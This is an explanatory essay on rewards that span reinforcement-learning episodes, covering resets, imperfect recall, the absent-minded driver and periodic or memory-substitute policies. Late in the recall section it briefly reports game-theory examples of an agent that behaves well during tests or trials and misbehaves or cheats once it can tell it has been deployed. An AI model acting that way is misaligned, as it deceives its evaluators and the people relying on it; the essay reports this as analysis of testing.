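# Rewards That Span Many Episodes, and Whether Agents Reset Between Episodes Can Exploit Them

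## What is a reward that spans episodes, and what does a reset remove?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines the agent's goal as maximising its expected *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each further step of delay. If γ is 0, the agent is "myopic" and only the next reward counts.

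Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as games of chess or runs through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a standard starting position and another episode begins. Most of the theory concerns what happens within one episode, but a *cross-episode reward* depends on actions or events in more than one. For example, a machine with three buttons might allow one press per episode and give a reward only if the button pressed comes next in order after the one pressed in the previous episode. Whether an agent can earn a cross-episode reward depends on what carries over between episodes, and the word "reset" is ambiguous about what does.

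### What a boundary can cut

Four things may carry over from one episode to the next, or stop.

The most obvious thing a reset can remove is the state of the environment, which in the textbook case returns to its starting point. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) studies the opposite arrangement, in which each episode begins where the last one ended unless something forced a reset, though the agent still adds up its reward one episode at a time. A cross-episode reward needs at least some state to persist between episodes. Even if everything the agent can see returns to the start, the machine has to keep a record of the last press.

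A reset can also clear the agent's *working memory*, which is whatever it carries from step to step without changing its *weights* (the learned parameters that training adjusts). In a recurrent neural network, working memory is the network's internal activity; in a language model, it is the text in the context window, plus any notes. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) drew a new starting state for each episode but let the network's internal activity carry over through a series of episodes in the same environment, wiping it only when the series ended. They called the series a "trial", but other authors use that word for a single episode, so *lifetime* is a safer name. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, do the same with language models. The game restarts, but the transcript of earlier attempts stays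 in the context window, and the weights do not change at test time. The 32,768-token window limited them to three episodes per game.

The third item is the return. When training works out how good an action was, it has to stop counting rewards somewhere, and the end of the episode is the usual place. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the episodic objective as the long-run objective minus the expected discounted reward from everything after the episode's end. The payoff of a cross-episode investment sits in the part they subtract. This cut is separate from the reset of the environment, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed with a simulated one-legged hopper. An agent that counted reward only up to the time limit, and knew how much time it had left, learned to throw itself forward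 and fall as the limit arrived. Another agent also went back to the start when its time ran out, but its training added an estimate of what it would have earned by carrying on. From episodes of 200 steps it learned to hop for at least a million. (That estimate covers carrying on from the same spot, not the episode that actually comes next, so it gives no credit for cross-episode rewards either.)

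Finally, the agent's weights carry over between episodes in ordinary training, which is how the agent improves. In research on models that adapt while in use, however, "episodic" often means that the weights are reset. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses "episodic" for methods that adjust a model to one input and then restore the original weights before the next, and "continual" for methods that let the adjustments accumulate.

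So two researchers can both call their agents episodic when they have removed different connections between episodes. Three narrower terms avoid this ambiguity. A *reset agent* starts every episode with the same working memory. A *persistent agent* keeps its working memory from one episode to the next. An *episodic learner* is a training method that credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The first two terms describe the agent while it acts, and the third describes how it learned. An episodic learner can therefore train a persistent agent, and training that counts rewards across many episodes can produce a reset agent.

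The term "episode" also needs care, because calling a stretch of time an episode does not determine where credit stops. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, a natural-seeming unit that a designer has chosen to call an episode, from the "incentivized" episode, the span over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. The two often coincide, but confirming that they do requires examining the details of the training process.

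### Clocks and consequences

If a button gives a reward on every seventh episode, whatever the agent has done before, the pattern depends only on time. In the three-button machine, it depends on the agent's own earlier presses. Khetarpal and colleagues make the same distinction for changing environments in general. "Passive" change is independent of the agent's actions and "active" change depends on them, though they also allow hybrids. Their taxi-driving agent, which meets a morning rush, a lunchtime and an evening rush every day, faces mostly passive change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar distinction for learning systems whose data change over time. A crash predictor trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter regardless of its predictions, whereas a news recommender can change its readers' interests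 by what it recommends.

When a clock sets the *phase*, the current position within the repeating pattern, a wrong press loses only that episode's reward. No action makes the seventh episode come sooner, so the agent gains nothing later by giving up reward now and only has to know the phase. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that any environment whose rules change with time is equivalent to one with fixed rules and a hidden variable, the time. If the agent can see the episode number, the seventh-episode button becomes an ordinary, easy task. When the agent's own actions set the phase, it can lose its place through a mistake, and it may also have to give up reward now to reach a better phase later.

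### Three small tasks

Three tasks separate these difficulties. In each, the agent makes one choice per episode. Every episode looks the same at the start, and nothing the agent observes reveals what it did in earlier episodes.

In the *next-button task*, K buttons are arranged in a circle, and pressing a button earns a reward of 1 if it is the next one around the circle from the button pressed in the previous episode. With three buttons, pressing 2 earns the reward after 1, 3 after 2, and 1 after 3.

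The *investment task* comes from Krueger and colleagues, who describe it as a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. In each episode, the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward is −½, plus 1 if it cooperated in the previous episode, minus ½ if it cooperates in this one. Cooperating therefore lowers the current episode's reward by ½ and raises the next episode's by 1.

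In the *code task*, the agent makes one press per episode and earns a reward of 1 only when its last m presses match a hidden sequence. In the example below, the sequence is 2-1-3.

Seven episodes of each task might go as follows, assuming the agent cooperated just before the investment task's first episode and had not pressed a button before either button task began.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
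|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-button: press | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment: action | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 2-1-3: press | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next-button task requires only memory. In episode 4 the agent pressed 3 instead of 2 and missed one reward, but the mistake did no further harm because, after any press, exactly one button gives a reward next. No press changes how much reward the agent can get later, so an agent that remembers its last press can do perfectly by maximizing only the immediate reward. An episodic learner can train such an agent. Without memory, an agent with one fixed choice presses the same button forever and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses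 at random does somewhat better.

The investment task reverses this, because it requires no memory but does require *credit*, in the sense of accepting less reward now for more in a later episode. The best long-run policy is to cooperate every time, which an agent with no memory can do. This averages 0 per episode, against −½ for constant defection. (In a run of known length, the agent would do better to defect in the final episode, since no later episode follows.) Within any one episode, defecting beats cooperating by exactly ½ whether the agent cooperated or defected in the previous one, so a perfect record of its past would not change the comparison. A learner that considers only the episode's own reward should therefore settle on defection. Krueger and colleagues built the task to check whether training methods really do this, and not all of them did.

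The code task needs both memory and credit across episodes. An agent must remember how much of the code it has entered to know which button comes next. The first two presses of 2-1-3 earn nothing in their own episodes, so an episodic learner has no reason to prefer them to any others. The demand for credit is milder than in the investment task, where the episode's own reward favors the wrong action. An episodic learner with a good memory would learn that pressing 3 after 2-1 earns the reward, but it would reach 2-1 again only by chance. Some codes are easier. If the hidden sequence is 1-1-1, an agent that always presses 1 collects the reward in every episode from the third on, so it needs no memory.

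Memory alone also seems not to be enough for language-model agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested agents trained with standard reinforcement learning on isolated episodes, letting them read their earlier attempts and written reflections on those attempts. Success within three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from 55.1% to 60.4% on Minesweeper, but fell from 75.2% to 74.0% on a simulated web shop. Agents trained across episodes with the paper's own method reached 55.9%, 74.4% and 89.1% on the same three tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of assigning credit across episodes, because those agents had also practised reading their past attempts during training. Earlier episodes in these tasks also provide only information, and the rewards in later episodes do not otherwise depend on them. Still, the small gains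 from memory are some evidence that a reset agent lacks more than memory.

### The assumption that these rewards break

Scoring a policy one episode at a time makes sense only if episodes do not affect one another. The textbook states in passing that the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended". Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, makes this assumption precise by treating the endless loop of training episodes as one process. The loop counts as episodic if it meets two conditions. The probabilities of moving to each possible next state must be the same at every episode boundary, whatever action the agent takes there, and the average episode length must be finite under every policy.

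Huang proves from these conditions that each policy has a unique steady state, which is a distribution over states that stays the same from one step to the next, and that the expected return of an episode equals the long-run average reward per step multiplied by the average episode length. If all episodes are equally long, the policy that does best in a single episode therefore also does best over the whole run. An episodic learner loses no reward by ignoring later episodes, because its actions cannot affect them.

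In the investment task, an episode is worth 1 more if the agent cooperated just before the boundary than if it defected, so the boundaries are not alike and Huang's first condition fails. The equivalence fails too, because defecting earns ½ more within an episode from any given start, while constant cooperation earns ½ more per episode than constant defection over a long run. The two button tasks also violate the condition, because what a press earns depends on the presses before the boundary.

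With the clock-driven button, the boundaries between episodes also differ, because the one before every seventh episode leads somewhere better than the others. But these seventh boundaries are all the same, whatever the agent has done in between, so the process is still episodic by Huang's definition, with true episodes seven times as long as the labelled ones. Grouping episodes into longer blocks doesn't make the three tasks episodic, because the agent's last presses in one block affect the next, however many episodes each block contains.

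It may seem that an agent must live through many episodes, with its memory intact, to find rewards like these. *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2020) argues for something similar, though its concern is where learning takes place, not rewards that span episodes. Conventional reinforcement learning scores an agent by its total reward over its whole life, which is known only when that life is over, too late for the agent itself to learn from it. Learning therefore happens across successive "generations" of agents, and Li wants to move it inside a single life. In Li's prototype, the numerical reward for an episode can depend only on what the agent observed during that episode, which would rule out all three tasks.

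A reset agent can easily follow the best policy in the investment task if something leads it there. The dispute therefore has to be about finding the reward as well as collecting it, and the claim to test is that only persistent agents can discover rewards that span episodes. The intuition behind the stronger view is that a reset agent never sees two episodes together, so it seems to have no way of noticing that one affects the other.

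## How much can an agent earn if it forgets everything between episodes?

A reset agent can earn cross-episode rewards without noticing that one episode affects another, since the machine gives a reward whenever the presses happen to fit the pattern. For the two button tasks, we can calculate exactly how often they can fit. Suppose the agent's weights stay fixed, every episode looks the same, and the agent can see neither the episode number nor any mark it made earlier (either could raise the limit). The agent then faces the same situation with the same working memory in every episode, so it must choose with the same probabilities each time, and its presses in different episodes are statistically independent. Its whole policy is a list of probabilities, one for each button.

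### Pressing the next button

In the next-button task with five buttons, let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities of pressing each one. The chance of pressing 1 and then 2 is p₁p₂, and the other four rewarded pairs work the same way. From the second episode on, the average reward per episode is therefore

p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₄ + p₄p₅ + p₅p₁.

A deterministic agent always presses the same button and earns 0. An agent that presses all K buttons equally often earns 1/K, because there are K rewarded pairs and each comes up with probability 1/K². With ten buttons, that is 1/10. If the agent instead chooses between only buttons 1 and 2 with equal probability in every episode, it presses 1 and then 2 a quarter of the time and earns 1/4.

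No reset agent can earn more than 1/4 when there are four or more buttons. This follows from the Motzkin–Straus theorem, a 1965 result about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of the pairs. A *clique* is a group of points in which every pair has a line. If each point has a weight of zero or more and the weights add up to 1, we can multiply the two weights at the ends of each line and add up the products. By the theorem, the largest possible total is ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the number of points in the largest clique. In the next-button task, the points are the buttons, the lines connect neighbours on the circle, and the weights are the probabilities. In a circle of four or more buttons, the largest clique is a pair of neighbours, so ω is 2 and the maximum is 1/4.

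*A survey on spectral conditions for some extremal graph problems* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2021) gives a short proof that works by shifting weight from point to point. With five buttons, it starts by giving each button a probability of 1/5, which earns 1/5. Buttons 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so no term of the sum contains both of their probabilities. The reward therefore changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one to the other, and it can't fall if all their probability goes to the button whose neighbours have the higher combined probability. Here the two tie, so the agent can drop button 3 and press button 1 with probability 2/5 without changing the reward. Button 1's neighbours now have a combined probability of 2/5 and button 4's only 1/5, so moving button 4's share to button 1 raises the reward to 6/25. Buttons 2 and 5 aren't neighbours either, and moving button 5's share to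 button 2 leaves the reward unchanged. Buttons 1 and 2 then have probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, and making them equal raises the reward to 1/4. From any other starting point, the shifting also ends only when all the remaining buttons are neighbours of one another.

With three buttons, every button is a neighbour of every other, so ω is 3 and the ceiling is 1/3. Two buttons are a special case because the theorem counts their single pair once, but the machine rewards both pressing 2 after 1 and pressing 1 after 2. The ceiling is therefore 1/2.

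| Number of buttons | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset agent, all buttons equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Reset agent, best policy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent that remembers its last press | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So an agent that forgets loses at most three quarters of the reward here, however many buttons there are. Forgetting can also make the best policy much harder to find. Suppose a machine rewards two consecutive presses whenever the pair, in either order, is on some arbitrary list. An agent with memory needs to know only one pair on the list, because it can alternate between those two buttons and earn the reward every time. A reset agent does best by finding the largest clique, meaning the largest set of buttons in which every pair is on the list, and pressing each button in it with equal probability. Its average reward is then 1 −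 1/ω, where ω is the number of buttons in the clique. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Motzkin-Straus Optimization on an Entropy-Computing Platform* (2026) uses the same equivalence in reverse, finding clique sizes by solving for the best weights, which correspond to the button probabilities here.

### Entering a code

Forgetting reduces reward far more in the code task. Suppose the code has five different buttons, such as 2-5-1-4-3, and a reset agent presses button i with probability pᵢ in each episode. From the fifth episode on, its last five presses match the code with probability p₂p₅p₁p₄p₃. Because these five probabilities sum to at most 1, their product is largest when each is 1/5, so a reset agent completes the code in at most 1 episode in 3,125 on average. A persistent agent that knows the code completes it in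 1 episode in 5, which is the maximum because no button appears twice and completed codes therefore can't overlap. Over 3,125 episodes, the persistent agent collects 625 rewards, while the best reset agent averages about one.

Even that one reward assumes the reset agent knows which buttons the code uses. On a machine with ten buttons, an agent that pressed them all equally often would complete the code once in 100,000 episodes. But knowing the order of the five buttons doesn't help the agent, because the same policy is best for all 120 possible orders.

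Codes that repeat a button are easier for a reset agent. For the code 1-1-2, the best reset policy presses 1 with probability 2/3 and succeeds in 4 out of 27 episodes, while an agent with memory succeeds in 1 out of 3. For 1-1-1, as in the investment task, a reset agent does as well as an agent with memory.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*. They draw a game as a tree of decision points and group the points that a player can't tell apart into *information sets*. A player has perfect recall if its current information set always reveals which information sets it has passed through and what it did at each. *Absentmindedness* is the special case of imperfect recall in which two points on the same path through the tree belong to one information set, so the player can't tell whether it has been there before. A reset agent in the button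 tasks is as absentminded as possible, since every episode of the run belongs to the same information set. This is only possible because the episode number is hidden. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that a player that always knows how many actions have gone by cannot be absentminded.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first.

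A driver who plans to exit at every intersection earns 0, and one who plans to continue at every intersection earns 1. Neither plan gets the driver home. A driver who tosses a coin at each intersection gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. More generally, a driver who continues with probability c earns 4c(1 − c) + c² on average. This is highest when c is 2/3, so the best policy is to exit with probability 1/3, which earns 4/3 on average, compared with 4 for a driver with a working memory.

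Picking one fixed plan at random before setting out never helps, because the expected payoff is an average over the fixed plans and so can't beat the best of them. In the next-button task, an agent that picks a button at random once and then presses it forever still earns 0. Drawing afresh each time can help, but only if the agent is absentminded, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein prove and credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If no path visits an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen at each information set, so the agent loses nothing by putting all the probability on the best action there. When a path does visit an information set twice, the same probability enters the payoff more than once, as c does in the driver's formula, and the best probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

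The paper is better known for a puzzle about what the driver should think on the road. Suppose the driver can't randomise and has sensibly planned to continue. On reaching an intersection, the driver considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 2 on average, against 1 for continuing. The driver has learned nothing new since leaving the bar, yet now wants to change the plan. Allowing randomisation doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who reconsiders at each intersection, and expects to apply any new rule at later intersections too, settles on exiting with probability 5/9. That rule is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

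Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves worked out one way to reconcile the two. Suppose the driver reconsiders only the present choice and assumes that any choice at another intersection will follow the original plan of exiting with probability 1/3. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. In their answer to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they had aimed to expose faults in the usual model of such problems.

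The ceilings for the button tasks apply to a policy that a designer or a training process fixed in advance, like the plan the driver makes at the bar. An agent that works out its choice afresh in every episode might reason like the driver who settles on 5/9, and earn less than these ceilings.

### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines a ratio for comparing such losses across tasks. The *value of recall* is what a player earns when it remembers everything it once observed or did, divided by what it earns in the original game. The version with recall adds no other information. In one example, a player earns 2/3 without recall and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall is 9/4. The player would earn 2 if it could also see the outcome of a random event that was always hidden from it, but the ratio excludes this gain because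 it doesn't come from memory.

For the absent-minded driver, the ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. In the button tasks, the ratio compares long-run averages. It is 2 for the next-button task with two buttons, 3 with three, and 4 with four or more. For the five-button code, it is 625.

Berker and colleagues prove that when a single player acts optimally, forgetting can lower its payoff only through absentmindedness or through random events that the player observes and later forgets. In a game with neither, the value of recall is exactly 1, because the player can work out a fixed sequence of actions in advance and doesn't need to remember carrying it out.

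Their bound for absentmindedness uses a coefficient for each possible ending of the game. The coefficient is a product with one factor for each action the player takes at each information set it passes through more than once on the way to that ending. Each factor is the share of visits to that information set on which the player takes the action, raised to the power of the number of times the player takes it there. If chance plays no part, an absentminded player can always reach the ending with a probability equal to its coefficient. The value of recall is at most 1 divided by the coefficient of the best ending.

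For the driver, getting home takes one "continue" and one "exit", so the coefficient is ½ × ½ = 1/4 and the bound is 4, above the true value of recall, which is 3. The bound is looser here because the driver also gets some reward for reaching the motel. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives a version with three intersections, where the driver earns 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. The coefficient is (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27, the same as for the code 1-1-2. The driver can earn at most 8/9 on average, so the value of recall is 27/4, which equals the bound.

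Berker and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the code task. A player called Lenny, whose memory resets every round, must choose "left" for the first half of n rounds and "right" for the second half, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. Lenny's best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. Similarly, a single attempt at the five-button code would have a value of recall of 3,125. The value for the repeated task is five times smaller only because even an agent with memory needs five episodes to earn each reward.

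The bound for chance depends on how many outcomes the random events have. If a game without absentmindedness has one random event with n outcomes, the value of recall is at most n. If random events follow one another, a recursive count replaces n. Suppose a screen shows one of n buttons at random in one episode, and pressing that button in the next episode earns a reward. An agent that forgets what the screen showed succeeds only 1 time in n, even if it can tell the two episodes apart. When a game has both absentmindedness and chance, the bound is the product of the two separate bounds.

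### Finding the best forgetful policy

The small tasks here have exact answers, but games of imperfect recall are hard to solve in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forgetful player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in its action probabilities, and that any polynomial can arise this way. The next-button task gives a polynomial of degree 2 and the five-button code one of degree 5. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the player has a single information set and makes at most three decisions. Berker and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to compute the value of recall, or to decide where adding a limited amount of memory would help most. The second problem remains NP-hard even if the best achievable payoff for any single-player game can be looked up instantly.

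Single-player games of imperfect recall are NP-hard to solve even without absentmindedness, according to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025). The paper also identifies a new class of these games that a computer can solve efficiently by reordering the player's actions. Carminati and colleagues convert games without absentmindedness into equivalent games of perfect recall, but the computation required grows exponentially with the amount of information a player can forget. Neither method covers an agent that can't tell one episode from another.

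*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of benchmark problems for agents with imperfect recall and tested several algorithms on 61 of them. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on only 28%. The other algorithms looked for policies that no small adjustment would improve, which may not be the best policies overall. The most successful were versions of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. They matched the best payoff found by any algorithm on 70% to 74% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent.

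A policy can be very bad even if no small adjustment improves it. In the five-button code task, for example, a policy of always pressing button 1 never earns anything. Slightly raising the probability of any one other button doesn't help, because the code would still require three buttons that the agent never presses.

### When remembering makes things worse

An agent acting alone can ignore any memory it has no use for, so if it acts optimally, recall never lowers its reward. But recall can lower it when other players respond to what the agent can remember. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot, Bobble, that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a little compensation, but if it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A forgetful Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. If it cheated, it would probably do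 so during the trial and be caught, so it behaves honestly throughout, and Alice can safely invest. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave honestly during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines the offer, so both lose the gains from the investment. For any fraction, however small, there is a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both with at most that fraction of what they earned without it.

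Some tests of AI systems rely on the same kind of forgetting. In one benchmark problem from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent earns 10 if it misbehaves after deployment and 1 if it behaves well, but it earns nothing if it misbehaves in a simulated test beforehand. The tester runs at most two tests. An agent that can't remember earlier tests never knows whether it is being tested or has been deployed, which gives it a reason to behave well at least part of the time. If it could remember two tests, it would know it had been deployed.

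An agent might therefore benefit from a promise to forget, provided others believe it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, model this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen information, and the other players can see the agent take it. In one application, a seller has valuable information but is afraid to show it to a buyer, who could then use it without paying. If the buyer is sure to forget whatever they don't buy, the seller can safely let them inspect it. For AI agents, Schlegel and Sun suggest secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Without such a check, the agent could keep a hidden copy.

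## What can stand in for memory when the agent is reset?

The ceilings on a reset agent's reward hold only if the agent can't see the episode number, finds no trace of its earlier presses and keeps the same weights throughout. Otherwise, a clock, a chalk mark or a change in the weights can give the agent information about the past despite the reset. That information can partly replace memory, and occasionally replace it entirely.

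### A visible episode counter

Suppose the K buttons are numbered from 0 to K − 1 and the agent can see the episode number, t. If it always presses button t mod K (the remainder after dividing t by K), it earns the reward in every episode after the first. With three buttons, it presses 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on. A reset agent that knows the five-button code can also use the episode number to enter the code one button per episode, so it completes the code in 1 of every 5 episodes instead of 1 in 3,125.

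This is an instance of Berker and colleagues' theorem. The counter rules out absentmindedness, so when chance plays no part, a fixed schedule does as well as a memory.

But an agent on a schedule can't adjust to what happened in the last episode. If it presses the wrong button by mistake, it loses two rewards, where an agent that remembers its last press would lose one, because the schedule sets its next press as if the last one had been correct. And a counter doesn't help when the right button was picked at random and shown on a screen in the previous episode.

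The counter also has to fit the pattern. Suppose the agent sees only t mod L, where L is at least 2, as on a clock face with L hours. If L is a multiple of K, the agent can earn every reward. Otherwise it misses at least one each time the clock comes round, so it can earn at most (L − 1)/L of the rewards. With three buttons, a three-hour clock is therefore better than a four-hour one, which limits the agent to 3/4 of the rewards.

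### Periodic policies

A policy is *stationary* if the agent follows the same rule at every step, and *periodic* with period L if the rule repeats every L steps. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, show how much a periodic policy can gain over a stationary one when the agent sees only part of its situation. In their main example, an agent moves along an endless row of numbered cells and sees only whether its cell number is odd or even. Action 0 is right in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is right everywhere else. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and returns it to cell 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always acts correctly gets a total discounted reward of 10.

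The best deterministic stationary policy scores 4.022. It always takes action 0, so it gets two steps right and one wrong, over and over. Sinha and colleagues then searched all deterministic periodic policies with periods up to 10. The table compares their results with the most a reset agent can earn per episode in the next-button task with three buttons.

| Period of the counter | Row of cells (maximum 10) | Three buttons (maximum 1) |
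|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.022 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4.022 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7.479 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.184 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 8.810 | 4/5 |
| 6 | 7.479 | 1 |
| 7 | 9.340 | 6/7 |
| 8 | 8.488 | 7/8 |
| 9 | 9.607 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.810 | 9/10 |

In the row of cells, period 4 does worse than period 3 because, on the first walk, its counter already gives the agent the information it would get from seeing the cell. The agent is in an odd cell at every odd step of that walk. A counter of period 3 doesn't show whether the step is odd or even, so seeing the cell adds information, and the agent can tell six cells apart before any combination of counter and observation repeats. A counter of period 4 does show it, so the agent can tell only four cells apart. In cell 5 it has to repeat what it did in cell 1, which is the wrong action there. The best policy of period 4 gets four steps right, makes this mistake, and then gets three steps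 right for every one wrong.

The best policy of period 3 gets five steps right and then takes a wrong action that it could have avoided. This helps because the agent returns to cell 1 just as the counter reaches its starting phase again, so the agent can repeat the same five correct steps.

A longer period is guaranteed to do at least as well as a shorter one only if it is a multiple of it. Running a three-step schedule twice gives a six-step schedule, but repeating it never gives a four-step one. In this example, no period reaches 10, because the gaps between the cells that need action 0 keep growing, but long enough periods get arbitrarily close.

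Sinha and colleagues study steps in a single continuing process rather than episodes, but their mathematics still applies because a run of one-press episodes is such a process. Each episode is one step, the machine's record of past presses is a hidden part of the state, and a reset agent acts only on what it currently sees. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that a series of changing episodes can likewise be treated as one never-ending episode in a larger environment. One difference is that Sinha and colleagues' learner counts rewards from later steps, which an episodic learner would ignore if each step were an episode.

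### Learning a schedule

Their algorithm adapts *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the learner moves one entry towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The periodic version keeps L tables, one for each phase. If the agent takes action a in situation z during phase ℓ, receives reward R and reaches situation z′, the update is

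Q^ℓ(z, a) ← Q^ℓ(z, a) + α [R + γ max Q^(ℓ+1)(z′, a′) − Q^ℓ(z, a)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′, α is the step size, and the phase after the last one is the first. The same result would come from ordinary Q-learning with the phase added to what the agent sees. More phases mean more tables to store, and the learner updates each table only once every L steps.

The values in the tables depend on how the agent explores. In the next-button task with buttons 1, 2 and 3 and a counter of period 3, an agent that explores by pressing all the buttons equally often in every phase is equally likely to have pressed any of them last. Every button then earns a reward a third of the time, so the entries in each of the three tables are equal. If exploration instead slightly favours 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, the previous press in the second phase was most probably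 1, so button 2 has the highest entry there. Choosing the highest entry in each phase then produces a perfect schedule. But if exploration slightly favours 3, then 2, then 1, the same rule produces the schedule 2, 1, 3, which never earns a reward.

Sinha and colleagues also found, in a test with six positions and a period of 2, that results depended on how the agent explored. With a counter, one way of exploring led to the best possible periodic policy, which scored 6.793, while exploring evenly led to a score of 1.064 and a third way to 0.532. Without a counter, the best deterministic policy scored 2.633, and ordinary Q-learning found it under one of the three ways of exploring. A learner that explores badly can therefore do worse with a counter than without one.

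*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proved that a version of the algorithm that can reward randomness also converges. Its final policy can remain random, which would help in the evenly explored button task because the agent would keep pressing all three buttons equally often and earn 1/3, while a fixed choice earns nothing.

In the code task, the counter gives the agent the memory it needs, but Q-learning still can't credit the earlier presses for the reward. Q-learning passes credit backwards through the value of the next situation, and here the next situation is the same whatever the agent presses, since all episodes look alike and the counter advances regardless. The entries within a table can therefore differ only in their immediate reward. For the code 2-1-3, only a press of 3 ever earns a reward. If the agent explores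 with fixed probabilities, button 3 ends up with the highest entry in all three phases, and the learned policy presses it forever. A method that compared the total rewards of whole schedules could find a perfect one.

Timing can carry information about chance events if the agent can change when something happens. Sinha and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the entrance shows the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end of a corridor of 2n identical cells. An agent that acts on its last m observations and actions needs m to be greater than 2n, but a policy of period 3 needs no memory, however long the corridor. If the sign points down, the agent waits one step before setting off. It then moves on a fixed rhythm, so the wait changes the phase in which it reaches the junction, and that phase determines which way it turns. The agent's position in the corridor stores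 the sign's direction, which is possible only because nothing resets that position along the way.

### Marks left in the environment

A reset agent can store information more directly if the room isn't cleaned between episodes. Suppose the agent in the next-button task has a piece of chalk. After each press, it marks the button it pressed and rubs out the old mark. In the next episode, it presses the button that follows the marked one. This rule depends only on what the agent currently sees, yet it earns every reward after the first. If the agent presses the wrong button, it loses one reward, as an agent with memory would, because the mark shows which button it actually pressed. Chalk is also more useful than a counter because the agent can mark a button that a screen displayed at random.

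However, the agent has to learn to make the marks. A mark earns no reward in the episode in which the agent draws it, so an episodic learner has no reason to mark the button it pressed rather than another. Chalk therefore removes the need for memory, but training then has to credit each mark with reward from a later episode. This isn't necessary if the mark appears without any choice by the agent, for instance if the last button pressed stays lit. An episodic learner could then find the right rule, since the light is part of what it sees.

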